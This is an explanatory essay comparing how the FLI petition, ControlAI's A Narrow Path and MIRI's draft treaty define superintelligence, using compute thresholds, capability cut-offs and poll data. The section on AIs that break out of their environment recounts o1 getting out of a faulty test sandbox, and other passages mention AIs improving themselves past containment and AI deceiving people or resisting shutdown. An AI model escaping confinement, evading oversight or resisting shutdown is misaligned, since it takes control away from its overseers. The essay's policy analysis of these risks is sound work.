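# How proposals to halt or prohibit superintelligence define what they would forbid

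## What must a definition of superintelligence do in a ban?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical form of AI that is far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. It would surpass artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that performs at about human level across those tasks. Many leading AI companies say they aim to build superintelligence. Since 2024, campaigners, researchers and legislators have proposed forbidding it, mostly because nobody knows how to control such a system and losing control of one could mean human extinction. Unlike a ban on landmines, a ban on superintelligence has to define something that does not exist, and the definition must be precise enough to exclude the AI in ordinary use.

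The three best-known proposals are a petition, a policy plan and a draft treaty. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised the petition, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). Its single sentence calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, and 134,015 people have signed it. They include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, and the political strategist Steve Bannon (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Staff of the campaign group ControlAI published the policy plan, *A Narrow Path*, in 2024. Its first phase sets out measures to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues,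 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It is the longest of the three, includes a commentary on its articles, and envisages a coalition led by the United States and China. American and British bills followed in 2026.

A treaty or statute needs a more precise definition of superintelligence than a petition does, because an inspector will eventually have to decide whether the work in a particular data centre is legal. Signing a petition obliges nobody to do anything, so its signatories only need to have roughly the same thing in mind.

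### From Good's machine to Bostrom's superintelligence

The idea of superintelligence predates the AI industry. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, credits I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, as perhaps the first person to set out its essentials. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep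 it under control.

Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, but his argument for an intelligence explosion relies on only one, designing machines. An AI that surpassed people only at AI research would satisfy that argument's premise but not the definition, so a ban that used Good's wording would not cover it.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gradually gave the concept its present name and form. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", which covered social skills and general wisdom as well as scientific creativity. Bostrom left open whether it would run on a computer or on cultured brain tissue, and whether it would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain in many fields. For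 example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. By 2014 his definition no longer mentioned the best human brains. It described an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", wording repeated in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016).

Bostrom called this definition tentative, which was enough for his purposes. *From AGI to ASI*, by a team at Google DeepMind (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), treats intelligence as a continuum and explains that it needs no precise threshold, since its subject is how AI might move from one region to the other. A prohibition, unlike either of these works, depends on where the threshold is set.

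### Comparison group, task range and margin

Bostrom's definition has three adjustable parts: the comparison group ("humans"), the range of tasks ("virtually all domains of interest"), and the margin ("greatly exceeds").

A hypothetical system, Larch, shows how much each one matters. An examiner tests Larch on 100 cognitive tasks, including drafting contracts, designing proteins and consoling a bereaved stranger. Larch does better than a typical adult on 97 of them and better than the best living specialist on 80. Its lead over the specialist is enormous on 30 of those 80 tasks and slight on the other 50. In this example, "virtually all" means at least 95 tasks and "most" means more than 50.

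| Comparison group | Task range | Margin | Tasks on which Larch qualifies | Superintelligent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | Virtually all | Any lead | 97 | Yes |
| Best specialist | Virtually all | Any lead | 80 | No |
| Best specialist | Most | Any lead | 80 | Yes |
| Best specialist | Most | Enormous lead | 30 | No |

Each row changes one part of the wording in the row above, and each change reverses the verdict on the same system. The cut-offs of 95 and 50 are also invented. Bostrom's wording includes no such numbers, and it leaves open whether the examiner should count wins at all. If she averaged the scores instead, Larch's 30 enormous leads might make up for its failures elsewhere. Genewein and colleagues use an average of this sort, the Legg-Hutter score, as a theoretical anchor, though no regulator could administer it. The score is an agent's mean performance over every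 task a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily.

The group of humans an AI is compared with is harder to specify than it looks. When Müller and Bostrom surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013, they asked about machines able to do most human professions at least as well as "a typical human", and one expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, remarked that people want a crisp definition but no standard one exists. He sets a much higher bar, defining superintelligence as an AI better than any human at every cognitive task, and likely better than all humans combined.

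A definition that compares AI with humans should specify what technology the humans may use. If it says only "humans", a court will have to decide whether they may use AI. Genewein and colleagues point out that people become more capable as their technology improves, so the human standard keeps rising. In the limit, humans could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it. Genewein and colleagues therefore say that a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

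The general definition of superintelligence excludes chess engines because it requires a system to outperform humans across a wide range of tasks, and an engine can only play chess. Bostrom did allow for "domain-specific" superintelligences, and *AI as IA* (2025) gives the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Words like "most" leave the required range of tasks unclear. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should have specified what they meant by "most", since "most professions" and "the professions most working people do" are different sets. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a similar criticism of every definition of AGI that rests on outperforming humans. Such a definition comes without a set of tests, a rule for combining the results or a pass mark, and whoever makes the claim picks the tasks. The paper's concern is that companies will declare success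 too early. Under a ban, a developer would instead have an incentive to look for tasks at which its system still failed. Such tasks may be easy to find. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that in 2024 AI models could solve complex physics problems yet miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry".

Writers tend to describe how far superintelligence would exceed human intelligence by comparing humans with animals. One definition collected in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) puts superintelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Bourgon also uses a mouse, or an ant. The comparison conveys that the gap should be huge, but it gives an examiner nothing to measure. It also doesn't specify what kind of gap counts. A mind could surpass humans by being faster, by working in vast numbers or by thinking better, which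 Bostrom called speed, collective and quality superintelligence.

### Scores and harms

The right row of the table depends on what the ban is for. If Larch is harmless, a definition built on the first row would be what lawyers call over-inclusive, because it would outlaw Larch anyway. But if Larch's 30 enormous leads include virology and computer hacking, a definition built on the last row would allow it and so be under-inclusive. A single definition can have both faults, banning harmless systems of one kind while missing dangerous ones of another.

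Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of "AI" may be too broad and needs refining so that it clearly excludes spellcheckers and image recognition. They decline to narrow it by restricting the treaty to machine learning, the family of methods behind today's models, because researchers might then develop another method that the treaty didn't cover and race ahead with it.

A definition that is too broad bans useful technology and probably loses political support as well. The harm from one that is too narrow depends on how bad one expects superintelligence to be, and people who expect extinction think even a single miss is unacceptable. MIRI's drafters reason this way, so they set deliberately low limits and rely on explicit exemptions to allow things like medical AI and self-driving cars. Someone who thinks the danger is remote would want the opposite arrangement, so people disagree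 about definitions partly because they disagree about risk.

A harm test is meant to avoid the scoring problem by defining superintelligence by what an AI could do to humanity. MIRI's draft treaty uses such a test, defining a superintelligence as an AI whose superhuman cognitive performance would enable it to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. This approach is attractive because, if extinction is the reason for the ban, it should not matter whether Larch consoles the bereaved better than a chaplain does.

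The drawback is that nobody can test whether an AI can destroy humanity, since the only conclusive proof would be for it to do so. An examiner could at least try to apply a score-based definition to a finished system. Whether an AI has this ability also depends on the state of the world. A system able to kill everyone with an engineered virus might lose that power if governments built much better defences, even if the system itself stayed the same. A test that mentions only extinction also leaves out much of what worries the public. The paragraph that accompanies the *Statement on Superintelligence* lists economic obsolescence first among its concerns, then losses of freedom and control.

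A middle option is to name particular dangerous abilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends this as more productive than arguing over the term AGI, and singles out highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. The last is Good's premise of a machine that designs machines. Such a list is easier to test than a general score or a general harm, but it protects only against the dangers its drafters thought of.

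### The definition and the trigger

Even with a perfect definition of superintelligence, an inspector could not tell whether a planned system would meet it. A ban on building superintelligence has to take effect before the system exists, and Scher and colleagues admit that no one can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before its developers train it. ControlAI's staff admit the same in the introduction to *A Narrow Path*. MIRI's drafters would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but since they can't, they enforce the ban through something else.

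A definition of superintelligence in a ban needs a trigger, a quantity that officials can measure and that stands in for the thing they fear. Arms control has long worked this way. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons to hinder the development of more destructive warheads. A numerical limit prevents the disputes that qualitative language invites.

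For AI, the usual quantity is the amount of arithmetic used in training. A modern AI model contains a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters. In a training run, computers work through data or practice tasks and repeatedly adjust the parameters so that the model does better. Each adjustment takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total count measures the size of the run. A compute threshold is a FLOP count above which monitoring or prohibition begins. In MIRI's draft, monitoring starts at 10²² FLOP and prohibition at 10²⁴.

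Those figures mean little without hardware. Sixteen H100s, specialised AI chips made by Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in 2025. On fairly optimistic assumptions they get through some 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so that

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or about a week. The upper threshold is a hundred times higher and would take the same chips two years. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to cross even the lower line by accident. A company can cross the upper one without difficulty: the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times the proposed maximum.

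A FLOP count is only indirect evidence of what a model can do, so a trigger based on it can cover too much or too little even when the underlying definition is good. A very large training run might produce only a better system for driving cars. The trigger also misses more over time, as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After three years at that pace, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what once took 27 times as much. Genewein and colleagues cite a more recent estimate of about sixfold a year, which would make the multiple 216. Somebody must therefore have the power to lower the threshold, and they will need a definition of what it is meant to prevent, even if inspectors never apply that definition directly.

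Under MIRI's draft treaty, if a developer breaks the training limits without authorisation, the parties are to presume that the developer was trying to build superintelligence. An inspector who discovered a secret training run above 10²⁴ FLOP would not have to show what the finished model could have done.

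## What does the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence forbid?

The Future of Life Institute launched the *Statement on Superintelligence* as a petition on 22 October 2025. Its operative sentence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and there is also "strong public buy-in". The sentence doesn't define superintelligence.

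The statement comes closest to defining superintelligence in a context paragraph above its operative sentence. That paragraph says many leading AI companies aim to build, within the coming decade, superintelligence "that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Strictly, this describes what companies want to build, not what the statement would forbid. A developer's lawyer could argue that the phrase describes only one kind of superintelligence and leaves the word undefined in the operative sentence. Signatories have still read it as the definition. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a fellow signatory, Jeffrey Ladish, who took the phrase to mean AI that can out-think humans in every strategic domain, including persuasion, hacking and politics, and not only in mathematics and coding.

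The word "development" is undefined too. Zvi interprets the ban as covering any action with a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence. Under that reading, companies could go on building ordinary AI, but whether the ban covered a project would depend on a forecast of what it might produce.

The conditions for lifting the ban also depend on the definition, since scientists can't agree that superintelligence will be built safely unless they mean the same thing by it. It isn't clear that the signatories do. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, quotes the actor Stephen Fry, who thinks superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. (The release is now dated March 2026, but it announced the October launch.) If Fry is right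 about the definition, the first condition could never be met and the prohibition would be permanent. In the same release, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, describes the petition as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The statement names no body to decide whether either condition has been met.

The range of signatories helps explain the loose wording. Besides Hinton and Bannon, they include Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of AI; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI; and Prince Harry. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* also lists eight Nobel laureates and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The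 number of signatories had reached almost 65,000 by the end of October and passed 120,000 about a month later. The latest figure on the institute's website, 134,015, was the same in February and June 2026, so the institute may have stopped updating it.

### "Essentially all" and "most"

In the press release, Hardin defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". This definition uses "most" where the context paragraph uses "essentially all", and it omits "significantly".

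Larch, the hypothetical system from the previous section, illustrates this effect. It beats the best specialist on 80 of 100 tasks, and its lead is enormous on 30 of those. The cut-offs for "essentially all" are the same as those used earlier for "virtually all", and only an enormous lead counts as significant.

| Wording | Tasks required | Tasks on which Larch qualifies | Forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
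| Context paragraph: significantly outperform, essentially all | 95 | 30 | No |
| Significantly outperform, most | 51 | 30 | No |
| Outperform, essentially all | 95 | 80 | No |
| Press release: outperform, most | 51 | 80 | Yes |

Larch would be forbidden only if both changes were made. For other systems one change is enough. Alder has an enormous lead on 60 tasks and is very bad at the remaining 40. The context paragraph would not forbid it, but replacing "essentially all" with "most" would, whether or not "significantly" stayed. Rowan is slightly better than the best specialist at all 100 tasks, so removing "significantly" would be enough to forbid it.

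The press release describes a broader ban than the context paragraph, because any system that meets the context paragraph's definition also meets the press release's, while some systems meet only the press release's. With these cut-offs, a system that fell short on six tasks in a hundred would fall outside the context paragraph's definition, but it would have to fall short on fifty to fall outside the press release's.

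Of the two systems, Alder is the more troubling one to leave out of the ban, because its 60 tasks might include designing weapons and designing better AI. The stricter wording would permit Alder because it does poorly at something like comedy. But the looser wording might also forbid a system that had mastered most of science and office work and posed no threat to anyone. It also comes closer to covering models already in use, which is a problem for the drafters of the 2026 bills.

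Both versions refer to "all humans", which could mean each human individually or all humans working together. The table uses the individual reading. Larch might not qualify under the collective reading, because a large laboratory can do things that its best scientist can't. Liron Shapira, introducing a debate on the petition in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, described superintelligence as surpassing the capabilities of the entire human species, which is closer to the collective reading. Bloomberg Law avoided the ambiguity by writing "vastly more capable than humans", but left out the range of tasks.

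### What the poll asked

Alongside the petition, the institute published a poll that used yet another definition. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, according to its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents read about "Superhuman AI", meaning systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Examples included making discoveries far beyond human researchers, outmanoeuvring human organisations, designing better AI, and running global shipping better than human-led institutions can. Respondents also read that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

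This is very close to the wording of the context paragraph. It keeps "significantly", and "virtually all" means much the same as "essentially all". The examples also make clear that the AI would outperform organisations as well as individuals, which the petition doesn't specify.

The headline result was that 64% did not want superhuman AI developed under current conditions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% thought it should never be developed and 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe. (Transformer's publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute.) Bryson Gillette classed another 16% as ambiguous and 16% as "bought in", meaning they would let development go ahead through normal business processes or as fast as possible.

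The press release reports these figures loosely. In Hardin's version, 64% want superintelligence held back until scientists agree that it is safe and can be controlled. But nearly half of that group had answered "never". Bryson Gillette and Transformer both describe the condition the rest accepted as confirmation of safety, without mentioning scientific agreement. Readers of the release would also assume that the 64% were answering about its looser definition of superintelligence, which respondents never saw.

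That mismatch probably doesn't change the overall finding. The poll also asked about "Expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 57% of respondents opposed developing it under current conditions, with 17% of all respondents opposed permanently and 40% opposed until someone had shown it to be safe and controllable. A system that outperformed all humans at most tasks would fall roughly between the two descriptions, so a majority would probably have opposed that as well. The result also suggests that many Americans would accept a wider prohibition than the petition's, since expert-level AI is roughly what others call AGI, which the petition doesn't cover.

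Max Tegmark, the institute's president, made a stronger claim in the press release, saying that "95% of Americans don’t want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible from 100. The other 95% includes the roughly 11% of respondents who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes, and everyone who was ambiguous or unsure. These people may not want a race, but they have not endorsed a prohibition.

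Polls of this kind are the obvious way to measure "strong public buy-in", so the choice of description would matter a great deal. Buy-in of 16% is weak by any standard. Greater familiarity with AI might not raise it. Bryson Gillette found that 72% of respondents who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, against 49% of the lowest scorers. The quiz may exaggerate that difference, because it gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, which is a reason to worry.

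### Too vague to become law?

The petition's most persistent critic has been Dean Ball, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In the debate that Shapira hosted, Ball called the ban and the concept of superintelligence "quite nebulous". He argued that a ban would need a legal definition, and that any definition lawmakers could agree on would probably outlaw things people want. He imagined an AI that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, was speeding up many sciences, including AI research, and reasoned about law and wrote software better than any human. He expected something like it by about 2030 and did not think it would necessarily be dangerous. He feared that in practice officials would pick a model number, for example by allowing GPT-6 and banning GPT-7.

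Ball's imagined system resembles Alder. The press release's wording would forbid it if mathematics, science, law and programming make up most cognitive tasks. The context paragraph's wording might well allow it, since Ball didn't mention persuasion, military strategy or the many other tasks that "essentially all" would include. His example is therefore a better argument against the press release's definition than against the petition's. His system would also do AI research, so people who fear an intelligence explosion would not accept his assumption that it is safe.

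Ball separately objected to the conditions for lifting the ban, in particular that superintelligence first be shown to be safe. He argued that researchers would have to build at least large parts of such a system to find out, and that only a specially licensed group could then do the work. That would give the group a monopoly, which Ball considers dangerous in itself. According to Zvi, Ball said he would have kept quiet about a petition that said "we shouldn’t do this ever". Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the petition a "Stop AI" letter. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised, because he had assumed the conditions were a concession to people like Ball.

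Tegmark gave two replies in the debate, and they don't fit together well. He first said that a law need not define superintelligence. Regulators could treat AI as they treat medicines, requiring a company to satisfy independent experts that its system would not, for instance, help terrorists make biological weapons or overthrow the government. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers to measure all of a drug's side effects, then weighs them against the benefits. It has no special rule against drugs that, like thalidomide, cause babies to be born without limbs.

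Ball answered that this was a licensing regime and no longer a ban on superintelligence, and he seems right. Tegmark's scheme replaces a performance-based definition with a harm test, but it still needs a rule for which systems must undergo that test. Tegmark suggested those that "plausible experts think could cause harm", a phrase at least as hard to put into a statute as "essentially all cognitive tasks". He also said he would be happy to start by requiring companies to make their safety case before launch, whereas the petition would prohibit development, which comes earlier. The difference matters because a company could build a superintelligence and lose control of it without ever launching it.

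Tegmark's second reply was that the vagueness was deliberate, "not a bug, but a feature". He said that laws against child pornography began with broad agreement that there should be some kind of ban, and that experts settled the age limit and other details afterwards. He had earlier made the same point about child labour. The petition was meant to create the political will to draft a law, and he would leave the drafting to people like Ball.

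Several signatories gave a similar defence. Zvi described the aim as common knowledge, meaning that people oppose superintelligence and know that others do too, which is also the purpose given in the context paragraph. Kokotajlo called the petition basically common sense and acknowledged that it was not a detailed policy proposal. The writer Scott Alexander defended vague statements of values as a first step towards specific plans, and asked why even the law Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, would have written a different text but signed this one to avoid quarrelling over small differences.

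Earlier petitions give this defence some support. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", a much more concrete limit. Commercial models passed that level long ago, and Zvi complains that opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a single sentence that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority and proposed no policy. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed it. The 2025 petition proposes a policy, as the pause letter did, but contains no number that could go out of date.

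The comparison with child labour is weaker because reformers could point to children in mines and mills, whatever age limit they favoured, whereas nobody can point to a superintelligence. Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagree about what intelligence and superintelligence are. He recalled that the AI Action Plan left out the word "superintelligence" partly because its many authors could not be sure they meant the same thing by it.

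## What does ControlAI's A Narrow Path forbid?

ControlAI tried to draft detailed rules a year before Tegmark proposed leaving that job to others. Andrea Miotti, the group's founder and director, and two co-authors announced *A Narrow Path* on 7 October 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. The prohibitions are in Phase 0, a set of national laws and policies meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 would add international institutions to keep rivalry between countries from undoing those laws, and Phase 2 would develop the science needed to keep powerful AI under human control.

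The 20-year figure is meant to test the plan, not to forecast when superintelligence will be safe. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a podcast interview from the same month, Miotti explained that setting a number makes the drafters check whether the whole list of measures would really stop everyone for 20 years, instead of whether each measure helps a little. *A Narrow Path* estimates that superintelligence could otherwise arrive within three to 15 years.

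### The definition and the policies

The introduction to *A Narrow Path* describes companies investing to create superintelligence, which they believe will surpass the collective capabilities of all humans. Like the petition's context paragraph, this is an account of what companies want to build. It compares superintelligence with all humans combined, which is the hardest comparison group to surpass.

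Miotti gave a less demanding definition when he explained the plan to the Future of Life Institute. He described superintelligence as AI "smarter than humans across a general range of tasks", and added that in many cases it could be smarter than all humans combined. A few minutes later he called it smarter than any human, or smarter than most humans combined. Larch, the hypothetical system that beats the best specialist on 80 tasks in 100, might well meet the first definition, but to surpass humanity's collective capabilities it would also have to outdo every laboratory, company and army. In *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), the futurist David Wood compares superintelligence with humanity collectively, and defines AGI as matching or outperforming nearly every individual person. Miotti's looser wording could therefore describe what Wood calls AGI.

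An inspector could enforce Phase 0 without choosing between these wordings, because none of the four policy headings Wood listed in November 2024 mentions superintelligence. One prohibits AIs capable of breaking out of their environment, and another prohibits AIs that improve other AIs "at machine speed". A third allows developers to deploy only systems with a valid safety justification. The fourth restricts the "general intelligence" of AI systems through licences.

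Nobody can measure general intelligence. Miotti defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals, and he concedes that researchers can't say whether a given model is at the level of a cat, a dog or a person. He compares the subject to the study of heat before thermometers, when investigators put one hand in cold water and the other in hot and noted the difference. A commenter on the announcement of *A Narrow Path* complained that the paper supported its claim that AI can rival humanity with a magazine article about giving ChatGPT an IQ test, and Miotti himself thinks such tests are not enough.

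If a proper scale for measuring intelligence existed, governments could find the level that leads to superintelligence and set the legal limit some way below it, as engineers build a safety margin into a bridge. Phase 2 is supposed to produce that scale. In the meantime, ControlAI would forbid the developments that it thinks would make every other limit useless.

### AIs that improve other AIs

A Narrow Path would ban AIs from improving AIs because a model that could redesign itself, or design a successor, might get round other restrictions, such as a cap on the computation in a training run or a requirement that the developer keep the model inside one data centre. If the model worked at machine speed, its overseers could not follow what it was doing. The ban targets the step on which Good's intelligence explosion depends.

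ControlAI coined the term "found systems" to avoid a ban on all software that improves other software, which would be absurd. Found systems are those that developers obtain by mathematical optimisation instead of writing them. For a language model, programmers write a procedure that searches for parameter values that make the model perform better, but they don't write the values themselves. ChatGPT is therefore a found system, while a tax calculator is not, because people wrote its rules.

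A Narrow Path would ban using one found system (software not written by hand) to improve another. Humans could still improve AIs, and handwritten code could still optimise other handwritten code. Ordinary training would presumably stay legal too, since the program that adjusts the parameters is handwritten.

In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Miotti said the clear case of what he wants to prevent is GPT-4 considerably helping to develop GPT-5. Using AI to transcribe a meeting about AI development or, as Nvidia does, to design chips would be legal. He was less definite when the interviewer, Gus Docker, asked about an OpenAI researcher who has a language model write code and uses that code to improve the company's systems. Miotti said that every legal definition has edge cases, that delegating more of the work to the machine makes it more dangerous, and that courts would settle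 the details. Companies would have to adopt protocols against full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds the next, and teach their employees not to attempt it.

Cases like that of Docker's researcher are not unusual, though. Miotti acknowledged in the same answer that Anthropic and OpenAI already used their current models to help engineers build the next ones faster. Whether the ban would have made that illegal in 2024 depends on the meaning of "considerably", which he didn't define. The exemption for chip design is also generous, because better chips speed up AI development as surely as better code does. The effect is slower only because the chips have to be manufactured.

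Critics of the plan focused on this ban. One commenter on *A Narrow Path* argued that it wasn't worth including, because it would address few dangers that the other conditions missed and would be either too unpopular to enact or too weak to be useful. To lower the "safety tax", meaning the burden that safety measures place on useful work, the commenter preferred to keep the other three conditions and rely more on policies that react to problems as they appear. One of the plan's authors replied that the definition of found systems had already reduced this burden a great deal, since the ban would affect only "a very small subset of all AI activities" and leave most innocuous software alone. Another reader asked whether nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT, were found systems, and thought the ban was still fairly onerous if they were.

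The definition excludes almost no modern AI. It separates AI from ordinary software, which few people would have wanted to ban anyway. The ban would allow ChatGPT but forbid using it to improve other found systems, so a lawyer or schoolteacher who uses ChatGPT would notice no change. AI developers would lose one of their most valuable tools. ControlAI proposes the ban in order to take that tool away, so the definition can't be used to rebut the complaint that the ban would be unpopular.

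The ban might also cover some safety work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes chatbots helpful and polite, usually starts by training one model to predict which answers people will prefer. That model then scores a second model's answers during training. Both models are found systems, and the first improves the second at machine speed. A statute would need to exempt this technique or define "improve" in a way that excludes it.

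### AIs that break out of their environment

Developers usually test a model in a restricted environment, such as a virtual machine with no internet connection. Miotti compares a model that can leave this environment to a prisoner who can open the cell door, since the restrictions no longer contain it.

Miotti's example comes from OpenAI's tests of o1, a model released in September 2024. The testers set o1 a capture-the-flag challenge, a computer security exercise in which the solver must retrieve a hidden piece of text. The exercise was faulty, and as Miotti described it to the Future of Life Institute, o1 gained access to the virtual machine running the exercise, started a new environment and solved the challenge there. It had crossed one boundary but had not left the server. Miotti admitted that people disagree about whether this counts as breaking out, and he wants outside inspectors,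 not the companies, to decide such cases.

The plan's heading refers to AIs "capable of" breaking out, so a developer could violate the ban even if its model never tried to escape. That makes sense for a precaution, but whether a model can escape depends partly on how well it is confined, and o1 might have been unable to get out of a better-built environment. Miotti's remedy allows for this by requiring a developer that discovers the ability to remove it or constrain it, which could mean building a more secure environment. The developer would have to withdraw the model only if neither worked. It would also have to prove that its model could not find a flaw that its own engineers had missed, which would become harder with each generation of models.

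ControlAI would not let a company avoid the rule by giving its model permission to leave. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the policy brief ControlAI later used to lobby legislators, would let a regulator forbid an AI to access external systems "even with authorisation" if the regulator judged the access unsafe by design. Many ordinary products, such as an assistant that reads its user's email, need access to external systems, so the regulator would have to decide how much access to allow.

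### Unbounded AIs

An AI is unbounded if its developer can't give good reasons, in advance, to think it won't do certain dangerous things. ControlAI took the idea from engineering. Before anyone builds a bridge, its designers calculate how many cars it can carry and how it would fail. AI developers can't do the same, and Miotti pointed out that they may still be discovering a model's abilities a year after testing it.

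Some systems meet the standard easily. Miotti described a neural network that looks for cancer in medical images. Its developers trained it only on such images and gave it no means of running code, so they can be confident that it will not hack anything. He considers AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, bounded for the same reason, since it outputs only those structures.

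Miotti disagreed with Docker's suggestion that "unbounded" was just another word for "general", because he thinks developers could bound a general system. He doubts that anyone could bound a full superintelligence. To bound a system, its developer would have to rule out capabilities that are dangerous or illegal where it operates, such as helping to make biological weapons, but would not have to predict everything it might do. The developer could show that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not worked out any from other material, or could find a way to inspect the model's inner workings and confirm that the capability was absent. ControlAI would let the developer choose the method.

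This rule may be the broadest of the four, given Miotti's own account of how little developers know about their models. Applied strictly, it would have excluded most of the general models on sale in 2024, even those with modest abilities. It would forbid a system because too little is known about it, whereas the petition's definitions of superintelligence would permit any system that nobody had shown to be superhuman. The rule is close to the safety case that Tegmark proposed, and Ball's objection to that proposal would apply here too.

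A bounded system can still be dangerous. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that a more powerful AlphaFold, covering most of chemistry and biology, would not turn against people on its own but could help someone create a new pathogen. He would address that risk through security and restricted access.

### Licences and the limit on general intelligence

ControlAI has no scale for measuring general intelligence, so it uses computation as a substitute in setting the limit. The plan has three licences, and ControlAI's brief, published by April 2025, gives thresholds for two of them.

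| Licence | Who needs it | Threshold | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of large models | 10²⁵ FLOP in a training run | A plan for managing risks, including how to shut the system down |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | Hardware tracking and checks on customers |
| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | None given | Continued compliance if they make the model more capable |

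The threshold for a training licence is ten times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training altogether. DeepSeek's V3, which is over MIRI's limit, would not have needed a licence from ControlAI's regulator. The compute licence covers much smaller operations. If an H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same optimistic rate as before, 100 of them reach the threshold, and at 2025 prices they would cost roughly $3 million. A data centre of that size would take

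10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds,

or a little over three years, to carry out a training run large enough to need a training licence.

Miotti also wants to cap the total computing power of each data centre, for a similar reason. In nuclear arms control, "breakout time" is how long a country would need to make a bomb once it decided to break the rules. Likewise, inspectors who know a data centre's computing power can calculate how long an illegal training run would take there, and so how long they have to discover it. A developer could divide the run among many sites, but Miotti noted that the slow connections between them would make this inefficient.

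Miotti said developers had already got better performance from the same amount of training by improving algorithms and by building models like o1 that do more computation while answering. *A Narrow Path* therefore includes a second trigger besides compute. Examiners would give an AI the same tasks as human remote workers, and if the AI did better, the law would treat it as though it had crossed a compute threshold.

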